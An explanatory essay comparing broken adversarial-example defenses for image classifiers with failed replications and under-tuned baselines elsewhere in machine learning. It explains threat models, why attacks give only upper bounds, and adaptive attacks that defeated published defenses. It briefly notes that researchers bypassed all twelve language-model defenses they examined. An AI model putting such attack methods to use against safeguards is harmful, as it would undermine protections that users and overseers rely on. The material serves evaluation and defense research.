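# Broken adversarial defenses compared with other evaluation failures in machine learning and science

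## Adversarial defenses, breaks and replications

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually only slightly, to make a machine learning model get it wrong. The textbook case is a photograph that looks normal to a person but that an image classifier mislabels. A defense is a model, training method or added component whose makers claim that it withstands such inputs. Carlini (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, wrote that several hundred papers had proposed defenses and that other researchers had quickly broken most of the defenses. In this literature, breaking a defense means showing that it is much weaker than its makers claimed, under conditions that the makers themselves set.

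Broken defenses may be the same kind of failure as well-known psychology results that did not replicate and inflated scores elsewhere in machine learning. Or they may be different, because the person who checks a defense is trying to defeat it. Any comparison has to start from what goes wrong when a defense breaks. Often the original experiment gave exactly the number its authors published.

### A number that reproduces and misleads

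Take Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defense that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024. It feeds a classifier several noisy copies of each picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, downloaded the official code and trained the defense on two standard sets of small pictures: CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. They then ran the test that the inventors had run, a ready-made battery of attacks called AutoAttack. Under attack the classifier still labeled 61.8% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and 47.9% of the CIFAR-100 pictures, in line with the figures in the inventors' own repository. (The defense paper gives somewhat higher figures for larger models, which its authors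 did not release.)

So far this is a successful reproduction. But Zhang and colleagues then built attacks for this particular defense, with the same limit on how much a picture may change, and accuracy fell to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. Nobody had misreported anything. The 61.8% figure is correct for accuracy under AutoAttack, but security depends on accuracy against an attacker who works within the stated limits, and the figure overstates that by some fifty points.

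SABRE, a defense that appeared at a leading computer security conference in 2024, owed its high score to a bug. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found that one line of the evaluation code withheld information the attack needed. Correcting that line reduced accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 to 0%. SABRE's developers revised their code three times, and Carlini defeated each revision on CIFAR-10. When he ran the last release unmodified, with its included reference attack, accuracy was 100%, but the paper had reported 93%, so he concluded that this release could not be the code behind the published experiments. SABRE's published score therefore overstated its security, and the final code did not reproduce that score. These two failures are independent, and much of the confusion about broken defenses comes from treating them as the same problem.

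### Threat models and the budget ε

A claim of security means little without a threat model, which states the limits on what the attacker may change, know and compute. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense itself, for reasons of science as much as security. Without one, the claim is either impossible to refute or too easy to refute, because an attacker with no limits could replace the picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

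Following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, researchers assume that the attacker knows how the system works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and hard to extract. Most defenses of image classifiers are designed for the white-box setting, in which the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters.

On what the attacker may change, the usual limit for pictures is a budget written ε (epsilon). If δ is the change that the attacker adds to a picture, the max-norm of δ is the largest change to any single value in it, and the rule is

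$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \le \epsilon .$$

A common choice for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Brightness values run from 0 to 255, so each value may change by at most 8 steps, though all of them may change at once. Changes this small are hard to see, but they allow far too many versions of a picture to check every one. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. If each number can take up to 17 whole-number values within the limit, a single picture has roughly $10^{3780}$ permitted versions.

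The budget also limits the accuracy any defense can achieve. At ε = 0.5, half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat gray, and no classifier can do better than guessing. The SABRE paper reported roughly 93% accuracy at that budget. Carlini pointed out that this result was enough to show, without attacking the defense, that the evaluation had gone wrong.

Attacks must also stay within the perturbation limit claimed for the defense. Adversarial examples beyond that limit may be worth knowing about, but Carlini and colleagues do not count them as a break, because no one claimed the defense would withstand them. The first version of the attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere exceeded the limit by mistake. It worked in stages and measured each stage's change against the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the changes added up to ten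 times the permitted size. Fort, who proposed the defense, found the bug. The figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected attack, which stays within the limit of 8/255.

Language models take text as input, the attacker can often write anything, and there is no natural ε. Researchers therefore usually report an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests or planted instructions that get through. The reasoning below still applies, except that an attack on a language model gives a lower bound on the true attack success rate, whereas an attack on a classifier gives an upper bound on robustness.

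### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. For a classifier $f$ and test pictures $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with true labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$\mathrm{RA} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon \,\}.$$

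Ordinary accuracy is robust accuracy with δ fixed at zero, and anyone can estimate it by running the model on a few hundred or a few thousand pictures. Robust accuracy is harder to estimate because the model must be right for every allowed δ, including the worst one, and random sampling mostly tests typical changes. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, while an adversary who searches for it may find it directly.

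No one can check every δ, so researchers use an attack, which is a procedure that searches for a permitted change that flips the label. If the attack finds one, the picture is not robust. If it finds none, either no such change exists or the search was too weak, and we can't determine which from the failure alone. Every robust picture survives the attack, but some fragile ones may too, so the share of survivors is an upper bound on robust accuracy. We can't tell from the attack how far the true value is below that bound.

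Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 pictures correctly. One attack fools it on 400 of them, so its robust accuracy is at most 60%. A second attack fools it on 150 of the remaining 600, which lowers the upper bound to 45%. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to 45%, because the other 450 pictures may have adversarial examples that neither attack found.

Notice how unimpressive the second attack might look on its own. If those 150 pictures are all that it can manage, accuracy under it is 85%, and a table with one row for each attack would print 60% and 85% and never show the 45%. For this reason Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each picture by its worst result over all attacks, and only then averaging. Write $c_a(x)=1$ if the model is still right about picture $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Then

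$$\mathrm{RA} \;\le\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\,\min_{a}\, c_a(x) \;\le\; \min_{a}\,\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\, c_a(x),$$

which in the example reads: robust accuracy is at most 45%, and 45% is at most 60%. A recent paper that scores this way is *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), on defenses for software agents that take in whole pages as images. One cheap defense, JPEG compression, kept 40.0% accuracy against an attacker who did not know about it. Under the worst of three attacks, two of them built with the defense in view, it kept 8.3%. The sample was only 60 pages and the interval around the second figure runs from 1.7% to 16.7%, but the two intervals do not overlap.

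The dismantling of Ensemble Everything Everywhere shows the bound coming down step by step. Zhang and colleagues report these accuracies, averaged over ten runs on 100 test pictures because the defense is itself random:

| Attack, at ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Standard gradient attack with many steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
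| The same, run on a simplified copy of the defense and then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging over the defense's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second team's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

A gradient attack works out which small change to each pixel most increases the model's error, takes a step that way, and repeats. Every row below the first gives a valid upper bound on the same quantity. Only the lowest bound is informative, and the higher ones are not evidence against it. A later attack could lower the bound further.

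Tuning an attack can raise the measured accuracy of a defended model as well as lower it. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) presents a defense for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, along with an attack that tries to cause an error and avoid the defense's detector at the same time. Accuracy under attack was 39.6% with no weight on avoiding the detector and 27.2% with a weight of 0.1. It rose to 34.7% with a weight of 1, which the paper attributes to a weaker attack. The figure to quote is therefore 27.2%, as an upper bound on the defended model's accuracy under attack. The undefended model scored 0.3% at a weight of 0.1, but because 27.2% is only an upper bound, the defense's real contribution could be anywhere from zero to 27.2 percentage points.

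For some models, a researcher can prove that no permitted change to a given picture will flip its label. The share of pictures with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues prefer this method where it is available. They also note its limitations, at least as of 2019: the network generally had to be specially designed for the proof to work, the certified robustness was small, and a proof about one set of pictures gives no guarantee about any other. Most defenses come without a proof, so the evidence for their robustness depends on how hard someone has tried to beat them.

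### Adaptive attacks

Trying hard to break a defense means using an adaptive attack, which is designed for that particular defense using knowledge of how it works. An off-the-shelf attack was designed around earlier defenses, so there is no special reason to expect it to find the weak point of a new one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, state that a defender therefore has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

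A defense can look strong before anyone designs an attack against it. In an early example, two research groups trained neural networks to detect adversarial pictures of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt both detectors and confirmed that they caught nearly 100% of the examples from two older attacks. They then trained the detectors on examples from a newer, stronger attack and tested them on fresh examples from the same attack, generated without using information about the detector. The detectors still caught 98.5% and 98%. In most sciences, a result that passed these tests would be considered well supported. But when Carlini and Wagner modified the attack to target the classifier and the detector together, it succeeded every time, with changes to the pictures only about 10% larger than before.

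### The record in counts

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detection defenses they examined. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from the machine learning conference ICLR and circumvented six completely and one partially. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed all twelve of the language model defenses they examined. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, reported that later analysis had shown over thirty peer-reviewed image defenses to be ineffective.

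These counts are not based on random samples, and Nicholas Carlini is an author of every paper that reports them. The nine papers from 2018 come closest to a census, since they were all the papers at that conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and two of their defenses were not broken. It would be wrong to treat the counts as a failure rate for defenses in general, and even harder to attribute them to bad luck.

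### Which kind of repetition a break resembles

Scientists who check each other's work have settled on the terms reproducibility, replicability and robustness for three different checks. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives the definitions used by SCORE, a program in which 865 researchers tested published claims from the social and behavioral sciences. Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data with the same analysis. Replicability means asking the same question of new data and getting a consistent result, which happened for about half of the papers that SCORE tried to replicate. Robustness means reaching the same finding from the same data by other reasonable analyses. Its fuller name, analytic robustness, distinguishes it from a classifier's robustness to attack.

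A defense is reproducible if running its released code gives the published score. Ensemble Everything Everywhere met this standard, at least for the models whose code was public, but the last release of SABRE did not. Carlini, Rando and colleagues tried to run 211 defenses with public code and reproduced 46 of the papers. They noted that they were not calling the others wrong, because much of the trouble came from outdated software libraries and missing instructions. Reproducibility also does not show that a defense works, since code that runs perfectly may implement a useless one.

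Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, use a broader definition, calling a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the data is correctly analyzed. By that standard, SABRE's score was never reproducible, because of the bug. Ensemble Everything Everywhere is harder to classify. Its inventors ran AutoAttack correctly but then drew a conclusion about security from it, and whether they analyzed the data correctly depends on whether that was an error of analysis or of interpretation. SCORE's narrower definition avoids this question and is more useful here, because it allows a score to be both reproducible and misleading.

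A break also differs from a failed replication. Replicating the original evaluation would mean running the same attack on new pictures from the same source, and there is no reason to expect the 61.8% to change much. The digit detectors did well on new examples until the attacker took them into account.

A break most resembles a failure of analytic robustness. The breaker keeps the model, the kind of test image and the threat model, changes only the method of searching for adversarial examples, and reaches a different conclusion. The two differ in how to decide who is right. SCORE gave each paper in its analytic robustness study to at least five independent analysts and counted how many agreed with the original. If four out of five agree, the finding looks fairly solid and the dissenter may have made an odd choice. Counting doesn't work for a defense, because robust accuracy is by definition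 a statement about every permitted change, so one successful attack decides the matter even if a hundred others fail. Informed people disagree about whether this difference is a small technical one or a fundamental one.

Views on broken adversarial defenses fall roughly into four camps. Some people regard the broken defenses as ordinary machine learning overclaiming, with the usual causes. Others hold that a security claim needs a different kind of evidence from a performance claim, so the usual remedies will not be enough. A third, more optimistic group thinks that breaking defenses is how the field corrects itself, and that a long list of breaks is a sign of health. A fourth group argues that defenses and breaks are both evaluated on the wrong thing, since real attackers do not limit themselves to perturbations with an ε of 8/255.

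The camps disagree on six questions. Do defenses overfit attack suites (the fixed collections of attacks used to score them) as models overfit benchmarks? Does letting authors choose the attack on their own defense distort results, as flexible data analysis does elsewhere? In gradient masking, a defense makes gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist. Is this the same kind of error as data leakage, where a model gets information it would not have in real use, or shortcut learning, where a model succeeds through cues that hold only on the test? What do a break and a failed replication each prove? Does it matter that the person checking a defense is trying to break it? How quickly are the errors corrected?

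## The view that broken defenses are ordinary machine learning overclaiming

On this view, the broken defenses need no special explanation. Machine learning researchers have repeatedly announced improvements that disappeared when someone else ran a fairer comparison. This happened with recommender systems and language models even though nobody was attacking them. Perhaps defenses also fail because their developers compare them against something weak, test selectively and claim more than they measured.

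### Habits of the field

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, criticized four habits. Authors present speculation as explanation, and they don't find out which part of a new method produced the gain. They also add mathematics that impresses more than it clarifies, and give technical results everyday names, such as "reading comprehension", that overstate what the experiments showed. Some of the examples came from Lipton and Steinhardt's own work, including Steinhardt's claim that data with many dimensions and irrelevant features give an attacker more room to construct attacks, which he made without running any experiment to measure the effect.

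The failure to trace a gain to its source probably matters most for defenses. A typical paper makes several changes to a model at once, reports a better score and never removes the changes one at a time to see which mattered. Often the gain came from hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training. In a defense paper, the high score may come from a weak attack, and the paper then explains why the defense works when it doesn't.

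Loose language also leads to overclaiming. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that "generalization" has a narrow technical meaning (doing well on new examples from the same source) and a broad one (doing well in the real world), and that people who confuse the two overestimate their systems. The meaning of "robust" can shift in the same way. In a results table it means accuracy under the attacks that the authors ran, but in the abstract it can easily mean that attacks fail.

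Lipton and Steinhardt admit they are guessing about the causes, but they suspect complacency in a successful field (an attitude that "strong results excuse weak arguments"), too few experienced reviewers for a field that has grown quickly since about 2012, and rewards from the press and investors for exciting claims. None of these causes is specific to security, and the problem isn't new. They cite a 2009 study of information retrieval, the field behind search engines, which found that papers kept reporting improvements over the same weak baselines and that these improvements did not accumulate. However, they wrote their essay to start a debate and give examples rather than rates, so it shows that the habits exist but not how common they are.

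In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues drew on a much broader base of 107 papers that examined evaluation practice in computer vision, language processing, reinforcement learning and other areas, and sorted the faults by kind. They distinguished a learning problem, which is one dataset with one way of scoring, from a task, which is what people care about, such as recognizing objects in photographs. Internal validity concerns whether a measurement is sound within a single learning problem. Poorly tuned baselines, contaminated test data and differences between two implementations of the same algorithm all threaten it. External validity concerns whether success on one learning problem carries over to others and to the task.

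Broken defenses fit this scheme. A score from a weak attack is an internal failure, because it doesn't measure robust accuracy even for the pictures and ε tested. If real attackers ignore ε, that is an external failure. Liao and colleagues list adversarial robustness among the fields with inadequate baselines. They report that the usual defense, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples produced by a gradient attack, did about as well as newer methods when training was stopped early.

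They also examined a random sample of 103 benchmark papers from four leading conferences. More than 65% used three datasets or fewer, and a similar share used at most two ways of scoring, so narrow testing is normal. We can't use the collection of 107 papers to estimate how often a typical result is wrong, since people mostly write such papers about areas where they already suspect trouble. But the same few faults appear across fields that have little else in common.

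### Old methods, properly tuned

The most telling evidence comes from studies that carefully tuned an old method and repeated the comparison. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) did this for the LSTM, a network design from 1997 that many newer designs were reported to beat. They gave the LSTM and two newer rivals similar numbers of parameters and used an automatic tuner to search for the best settings of each, running about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. The models had to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of text. They were scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

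| Model, with 24 to 28 million parameters | Best earlier score | Score after re-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network (2016) | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by automated search (2016) | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues retrained the best models from different random starting points to see how much luck mattered, and concluded that a gap of 1.0 was reliable. They couldn't rule out that their setup favored the LSTM, but thought it more likely that the inventors of the Recurrent Highway Network had already tuned it harder than anyone had tuned the LSTM. They called this "nearly unavoidable during model development". The LSTM also won on a second collection of text. On a third, where training was much shorter than in earlier work, the three designs were nearly level and slightly behind the best published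 result. Overall, they concluded that the three designs were closely matched and that most of the apparent differences had come from how people trained them.

In metric learning, a network learns to place similar pictures close together. Papers in this area often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested thirteen training methods, plus one variant, on three standard sets of pictures. They gave every method the same network, image processing and tuning budget of 50 rounds, chose settings without looking at the test pictures, and averaged the results of ten training runs. They measured how often the picture placed closest to a given one was of the same kind. The contrastive loss came first on photographs of birds, with 68.1%. The best newer methods beat it by only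 three or four points on the other two sets, with 85.5% against 81.8% on cars and 76.2% against 73.1% on products.

The advertised doubling had several causes. Some authors gave their own method a better network than its rivals had, and many chose when to stop training by watching the test score. Others copied scores for the old methods that were too low, instead of running those methods themselves. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of these scores to a 2016 paper whose implementation used only a fraction of the available image pairs and set one important parameter about ten times too high.

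Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) found a similar result for recommender systems in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* They searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed deep learning methods for choosing a short list of items to show a user. They could reproduce seven. They ran those seven with the settings reported in the original papers and compared them with simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, which they tuned over 35 trials each. Six of the seven often lost to a simple method. The seventh beat all the simple methods by 10% to 20% but had no consistent advantage over a well-tuned linear model. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everybody worked best. It put the item the user had chosen into a list of five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural network.

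One of the seven cases resembles SABRE, the defense with the bug in its evaluation code. A method called SpectralCF beat every simple method by a wide margin on the training and test split that its authors had released. The paper described the split as random, but Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noticed that the popularity of items in the released test set was nothing like what a random split would give. When they made their own random split, SpectralCF did no better than recommending popular items. They asked the authors about the discrepancy and got no explanation.

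In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, small details of the code turned out to matter as much as the ideas. Liao and colleagues describe a test of three implementations of one algorithm on the same simulated running task. The best earned an average reward of nearly 2,000 and the next best about 500. They also cite work on PPO, a popular algorithm meant to improve on its predecessor, TRPO. Much of PPO's advantage came from a handful of coding tricks. TRPO with the tricks beat PPO without them, though PPO still won when both or neither had them. Also in 2021, Agarwal and co-workers re-examined prominent papers in the field and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their inventors had claimed.

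### Since 2021

Most of the models in these studies are now of historical interest, but researchers still make the same mistake. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) extended the earlier study in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, and found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. In 2024, Liu and co-workers proposed a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, and said it improved on the standard one. Another researcher, Jordan, reported on Twitter that they had tuned the standard optimizer badly. This account comes from *Position* by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), who want conferences to set up a track for refutations and concede that such stories probably have two sides.

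Schaeffer and colleagues nearly state this section's view. They are interested in results that are reproducible and technically correct but come with a misleading story, which also fairly describes Ensemble Everything Everywhere. Their examples begin with machine learning security, including Carlini and Wagner's work from 2017 and that of Athalye and colleagues from 2018, and go on to reinforcement learning, the scaling of language models and several other topics. They do not suggest that security is a special case.

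One of the contested papers they discuss is a borderline case. It won an award at a 2022 conference for a technique that condenses a training set into a few artificial examples, and it claimed that the technique also protected the privacy of the people in the data. Carlini and co-workers answered that the technique gave no demonstrable improvement in privacy over a naive baseline, and that a standard method was better all round. This claim about protection therefore failed as claims about recommender systems do, in comparison with simpler methods.

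Other items on the list are less like a broken defense. Several papers had predicted that future models would degrade rapidly as they learned from the output of earlier models, an effect known as model collapse. Critics, including some of Schaeffer's co-authors, replied that this happens only if each model learns from nothing but its predecessor's output, and that there is little or no decline with a realistic mixture of real and artificial data. They accepted that the conclusion followed from the assumption but rejected the assumption, whereas someone who breaks a defense keeps its threat model and shows that the conclusion is false. In neuroscience-inspired AI, several papers claimed that patterns of activity found in mammalian brains emerge by themselves in networks trained to navigate. Schaeffer and others showed that the researchers had subtly built the patterns in, which is closer to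 Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint about unsupported explanations. The list is good evidence that misleading results occur throughout machine learning, but weaker evidence that they have one cause.

In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) draw a distinction that can describe what the cases share. They separate verifying a result by rerunning the original code from verifying a conclusion by testing the idea with independent methods, and they think machine learning is much better at the former. They also compare hyperparameter search to the flexible data analysis that contributed to psychology's reproducibility crisis.

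### Under-tuned rivals and under-tuned attacks

The parallel between a weak baseline and a weak attack can be made exact. Suppose a paper reports that a new method leads an old one by $g$ points. Let $G$ be the lead it would have if both methods were tuned as well as possible, and let $u_{\text{old}}$ and $u_{\text{new}}$ be the points that each loses through imperfect tuning. Neither of these can be negative, and

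$$g = G + u_{\text{old}} - u_{\text{new}} .$$

In the Penn Treebank table, the Recurrent Highway Network's published lead over the LSTM was 69.0 − 65.4 = 3.6. If we treat the re-tuned scores as the best possible ones, the LSTM's published score was 10.7 points worse than its best, and the Recurrent Highway Network's was 3.2 points worse. $G$ is then 3.6 − 10.7 + 3.2 = −3.9, so the newer design was really behind.

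For a defense, let $r$ be the reported accuracy under attack and $m$ the share of test pictures for which a permitted adversarial example exists but the attack missed it. Then

$$r = \mathrm{RA} + m .$$

Here $m$ plays the same role as $u_{\text{old}}$. In both cases, the new method looks good because its authors got too little out of the baseline or attack they tested it against, and they had every reason to stop trying once the numbers looked right. The problem is worse for defenses. Authors who tune their own method carelessly lose some of their exaggerated lead, because $u_{\text{new}}$ has a minus sign, but the formula for $r$ has no such term, so a weak attack can only raise the reported figure.

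A defense paper can make both mistakes by running a weak attack and comparing the new defense's score with that of an older defense whose training nobody tuned, as in the early stopping case that Liao and colleagues mention.

### The missing published score

An obvious objection is that nobody has yet attacked a new defense, so there is no best attack to look up. An author who claims to beat the LSTM can look up its best published score, and so can a reviewer. A reviewer who sees 61.8% for a new defense has nothing to compare it with.

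But the published record didn't help much in the cases above. The LSTM's score was public, yet it was more than ten points worse than the model could achieve. In metric learning, the published scores were part of the problem because authors trusted and repeated them. A published score shows only that a method can do at least that well, just as an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Even Melis and colleagues didn't find the LSTM's limit, since Merity and co-workers, working in parallel, reached 57.3 with one of about the same size. The best possible baseline is therefore as unknown as the best possible attack, and the practical remedy in both cases is to work about as hard on the baseline or attack as on one's own idea.

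I think this answers the objection as stated, but it leaves something out.

 

Re-tuning a baseline usually leaves the new method's own score unchanged. The Recurrent Highway Network did reach 65.4, and Melis and colleagues got it to do better. It lost its place in the ranking, but anyone already using it still had a model that worked as described. A better attack on a defense, by contrast, lowers the defense's own score, as happened with Ensemble Everything Everywhere, and anyone who had relied on the old score would have had far less protection than they thought.

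Better tuning alone also seems unlikely to have exposed that defense. Zhang and colleagues caused about 24 of the 51 points it lost on CIFAR-10 by running a standard gradient attack for many steps and, later, by tuning their final attack further. They caused nearly all the rest by attacking a simplified copy of the defense and averaging over its randomness. The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. The 24 points look much like the shortfall of an untuned baseline, but to get the others, someone had to study how this particular defense worked and design an attack around it.

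## The view that a security claim needs a different kind of evidence

Authors can improve a weak attack, like a weak baseline, by working on it more. The two are less alike when authors have to decide how much work is enough. Attacking harder can reduce m, the share of pictures on which the attack misses an adversarial example, but authors can't measure m, and no held-out test set (examples kept back from training) will show them when it has reached zero.

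Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because a defense's developers must show that no permitted attack defeats it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, contrast this with the rest of machine learning, where measuring performance is often as trivial as computing accuracy on held-out data. Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed twelve defenses for language models, hold that only the result against the strongest possible attacker matters. They point out that cryptographers define security against every attacker within stated limits on computation.

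### Sampling and searching

The ordinary claim and the security claim look alike when written side by side:

$$\mathrm{Accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)=y\big]$$

$$\mathrm{RA} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\big]$$

Standard accuracy and robust accuracy are both averages over pictures, so testing more pictures reduces the sampling error in both. If a model gets 90% of 1,000 test pictures right, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points either way, and with 10,000 pictures it is about 0.6. But robust accuracy counts a picture as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed change, and testing more pictures doesn't help establish that for any one of them. Running the same weak attack on ten times as many pictures gives a more precise estimate of accuracy against that attack, which still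 overstates robust accuracy.

Sampling changes to a single picture doesn't help much either. Suppose that the changes that fool the model fill a share q of the allowed region. The chance that N random tries find at least one of them is

$$1-(1-q)^N \approx qN \quad \text{when } qN \text{ is small}.$$

If q, the chance that a single try succeeds, is one in a million, then 10,000 tries have about a 1% chance of producing at least one success. Raising that chance to 95% takes about three million tries. If three million tries all fail, the tester can be fairly confident that q is below one in a million, but this doesn't establish the original claim that q is zero.

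A toy classifier shows why a directed search works so much better than random changes. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by +1 or −1, adds up the results and labels the picture "cat" if the total is positive. Randomly pushing each number up or down by ε typically shifts the total by √3072 × ε, or about 55ε, because most of the pushes cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can push every number in the harmful direction and shift the total by 3,072ε. If the picture's total is 4.75 times the typical random shift, about one random change in a million makes it negative. The attacker succeeds on the first try and needs changes less than a tenth as large. Real networks are more complicated, but a gradient gives an attacker similar information about direction.

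For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend random search only as a sanity check. If random noise fools the model where the main attack failed, something is wrong with the main attack. Even if both fail, concluding that the model is robust would be a logical error, as *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues.

### An attacker who knows the defense and moves second

How well a search goes depends on what the searcher knows. Kerckhoffs' principle, from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers, is that only the key should need to stay secret. The reasons are practical, since many people have to know a design, any of them may leak it, and replacing it takes much longer than issuing a new key.

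Few parts of a defended classifier could serve as a secret key. Carlini and colleagues accept as secret the random noise that a model draws afresh each time, as long as the attacker knows how the model draws it. They reject a fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. They also see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in their 2017 work on detectors, but only to show that some detectors failed even against this attacker. They later regretted not making this clear and asked others not to cite the paper in support of such tests.

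The attacker also has the advantage of acting after the defender. Many developers test a defense against existing attacks, but its users face attackers who can study the defense before choosing an attack.

Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much it costs to break. They accept defenses that would take an infeasible amount of computation to defeat, as good ciphers do, but not defenses that a cluster of graphics processors can break within 24 hours. This assumption is the easiest to dispute, since much of practical security consists of making an attack cost more than it earns.

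### A defense as a theorem

Zimmermann and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a long and difficult proof that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are far harder to solve than their solutions are to check. A skeptic could refute the proof by finding a fast algorithm for one of the hard problems, but that would be a major discovery, so mathematicians look for a mistake in the argument instead.

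On this view, researchers should treat a defense as a theorem and its evaluation as the proof. At present, critics have to produce working adversarial examples before anyone accepts that they have broken a defense. Under the proposal, it would be enough to say "there is a flaw in your proof on line 9". Researchers would assume that a defense is not robust until its developers showed otherwise.

SABRE fits the proposal almost literally. By this standard, the paper's claim failed when Carlini found the faulty line in its evaluation code, before he corrected the error and reran the attack.

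A theorem with a bad proof may still be true, and Zimmermann and colleagues accept that a defense with a flawed evaluation may still work. Their point is that the evaluation gives nobody a reason to believe so. (They also built a test for such flaws, which plants adversarial examples in a modified copy of the model and checks whether the developers' attack finds them.)

When a weak attack fails, it provides little evidence that a defense is strong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one defense in ten is as strong as its developers claim, and that their attack would expose 20% of the others. If the attack fails, the chance that the defense is as strong as claimed rises from 10% to only about 12%. If the attack would expose 95% of the weaker defenses, the chance rises to 69%. Even then, nearly a third of the defenses that survive are weaker than claimed. The analogy with proof fails here,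 because a correct proof leaves no chance that the claim is false.

### Certified defenses

A certified defense does come with a proof, which covers every change within ε to a given picture.

One method uses the Lipschitz constant K, which is the most that a model's score can change for each unit of distance that the input moves. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels according to whether its score f(x) is positive or negative. To flip the answer, an attacker has to change the score by at least |f(x)|, so the answer is safe within a radius of

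$$r = \frac{|f(x)|}{K}.$$

Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on K, but the bound can be far too large. If each of twenty layers can double a distance, the product is about a million and the certified radius shrinks to almost nothing. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building networks from layers that never increase a distance, which keeps K at 1 or below.

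Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel value in the image with its allowed range, then computes a range for each neuron's value, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, no permitted change to the image can change the predicted label. The computed ranges contain every possible value, but they can be much wider than necessary. For example, if two neurons always hold the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the method computes a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for their difference, although it is always zero.

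In randomized smoothing, the model classifies many noisy copies of a picture and the most common answer wins. Let p₁ be a lower confidence bound on the winner's share of the votes, p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and σ the strength of the noise. The certified radius is

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. Here sampling does support a claim about every permitted change, though only with high probability. It can do so because a theorem connects the vote on one picture with the votes on all the pictures around it.

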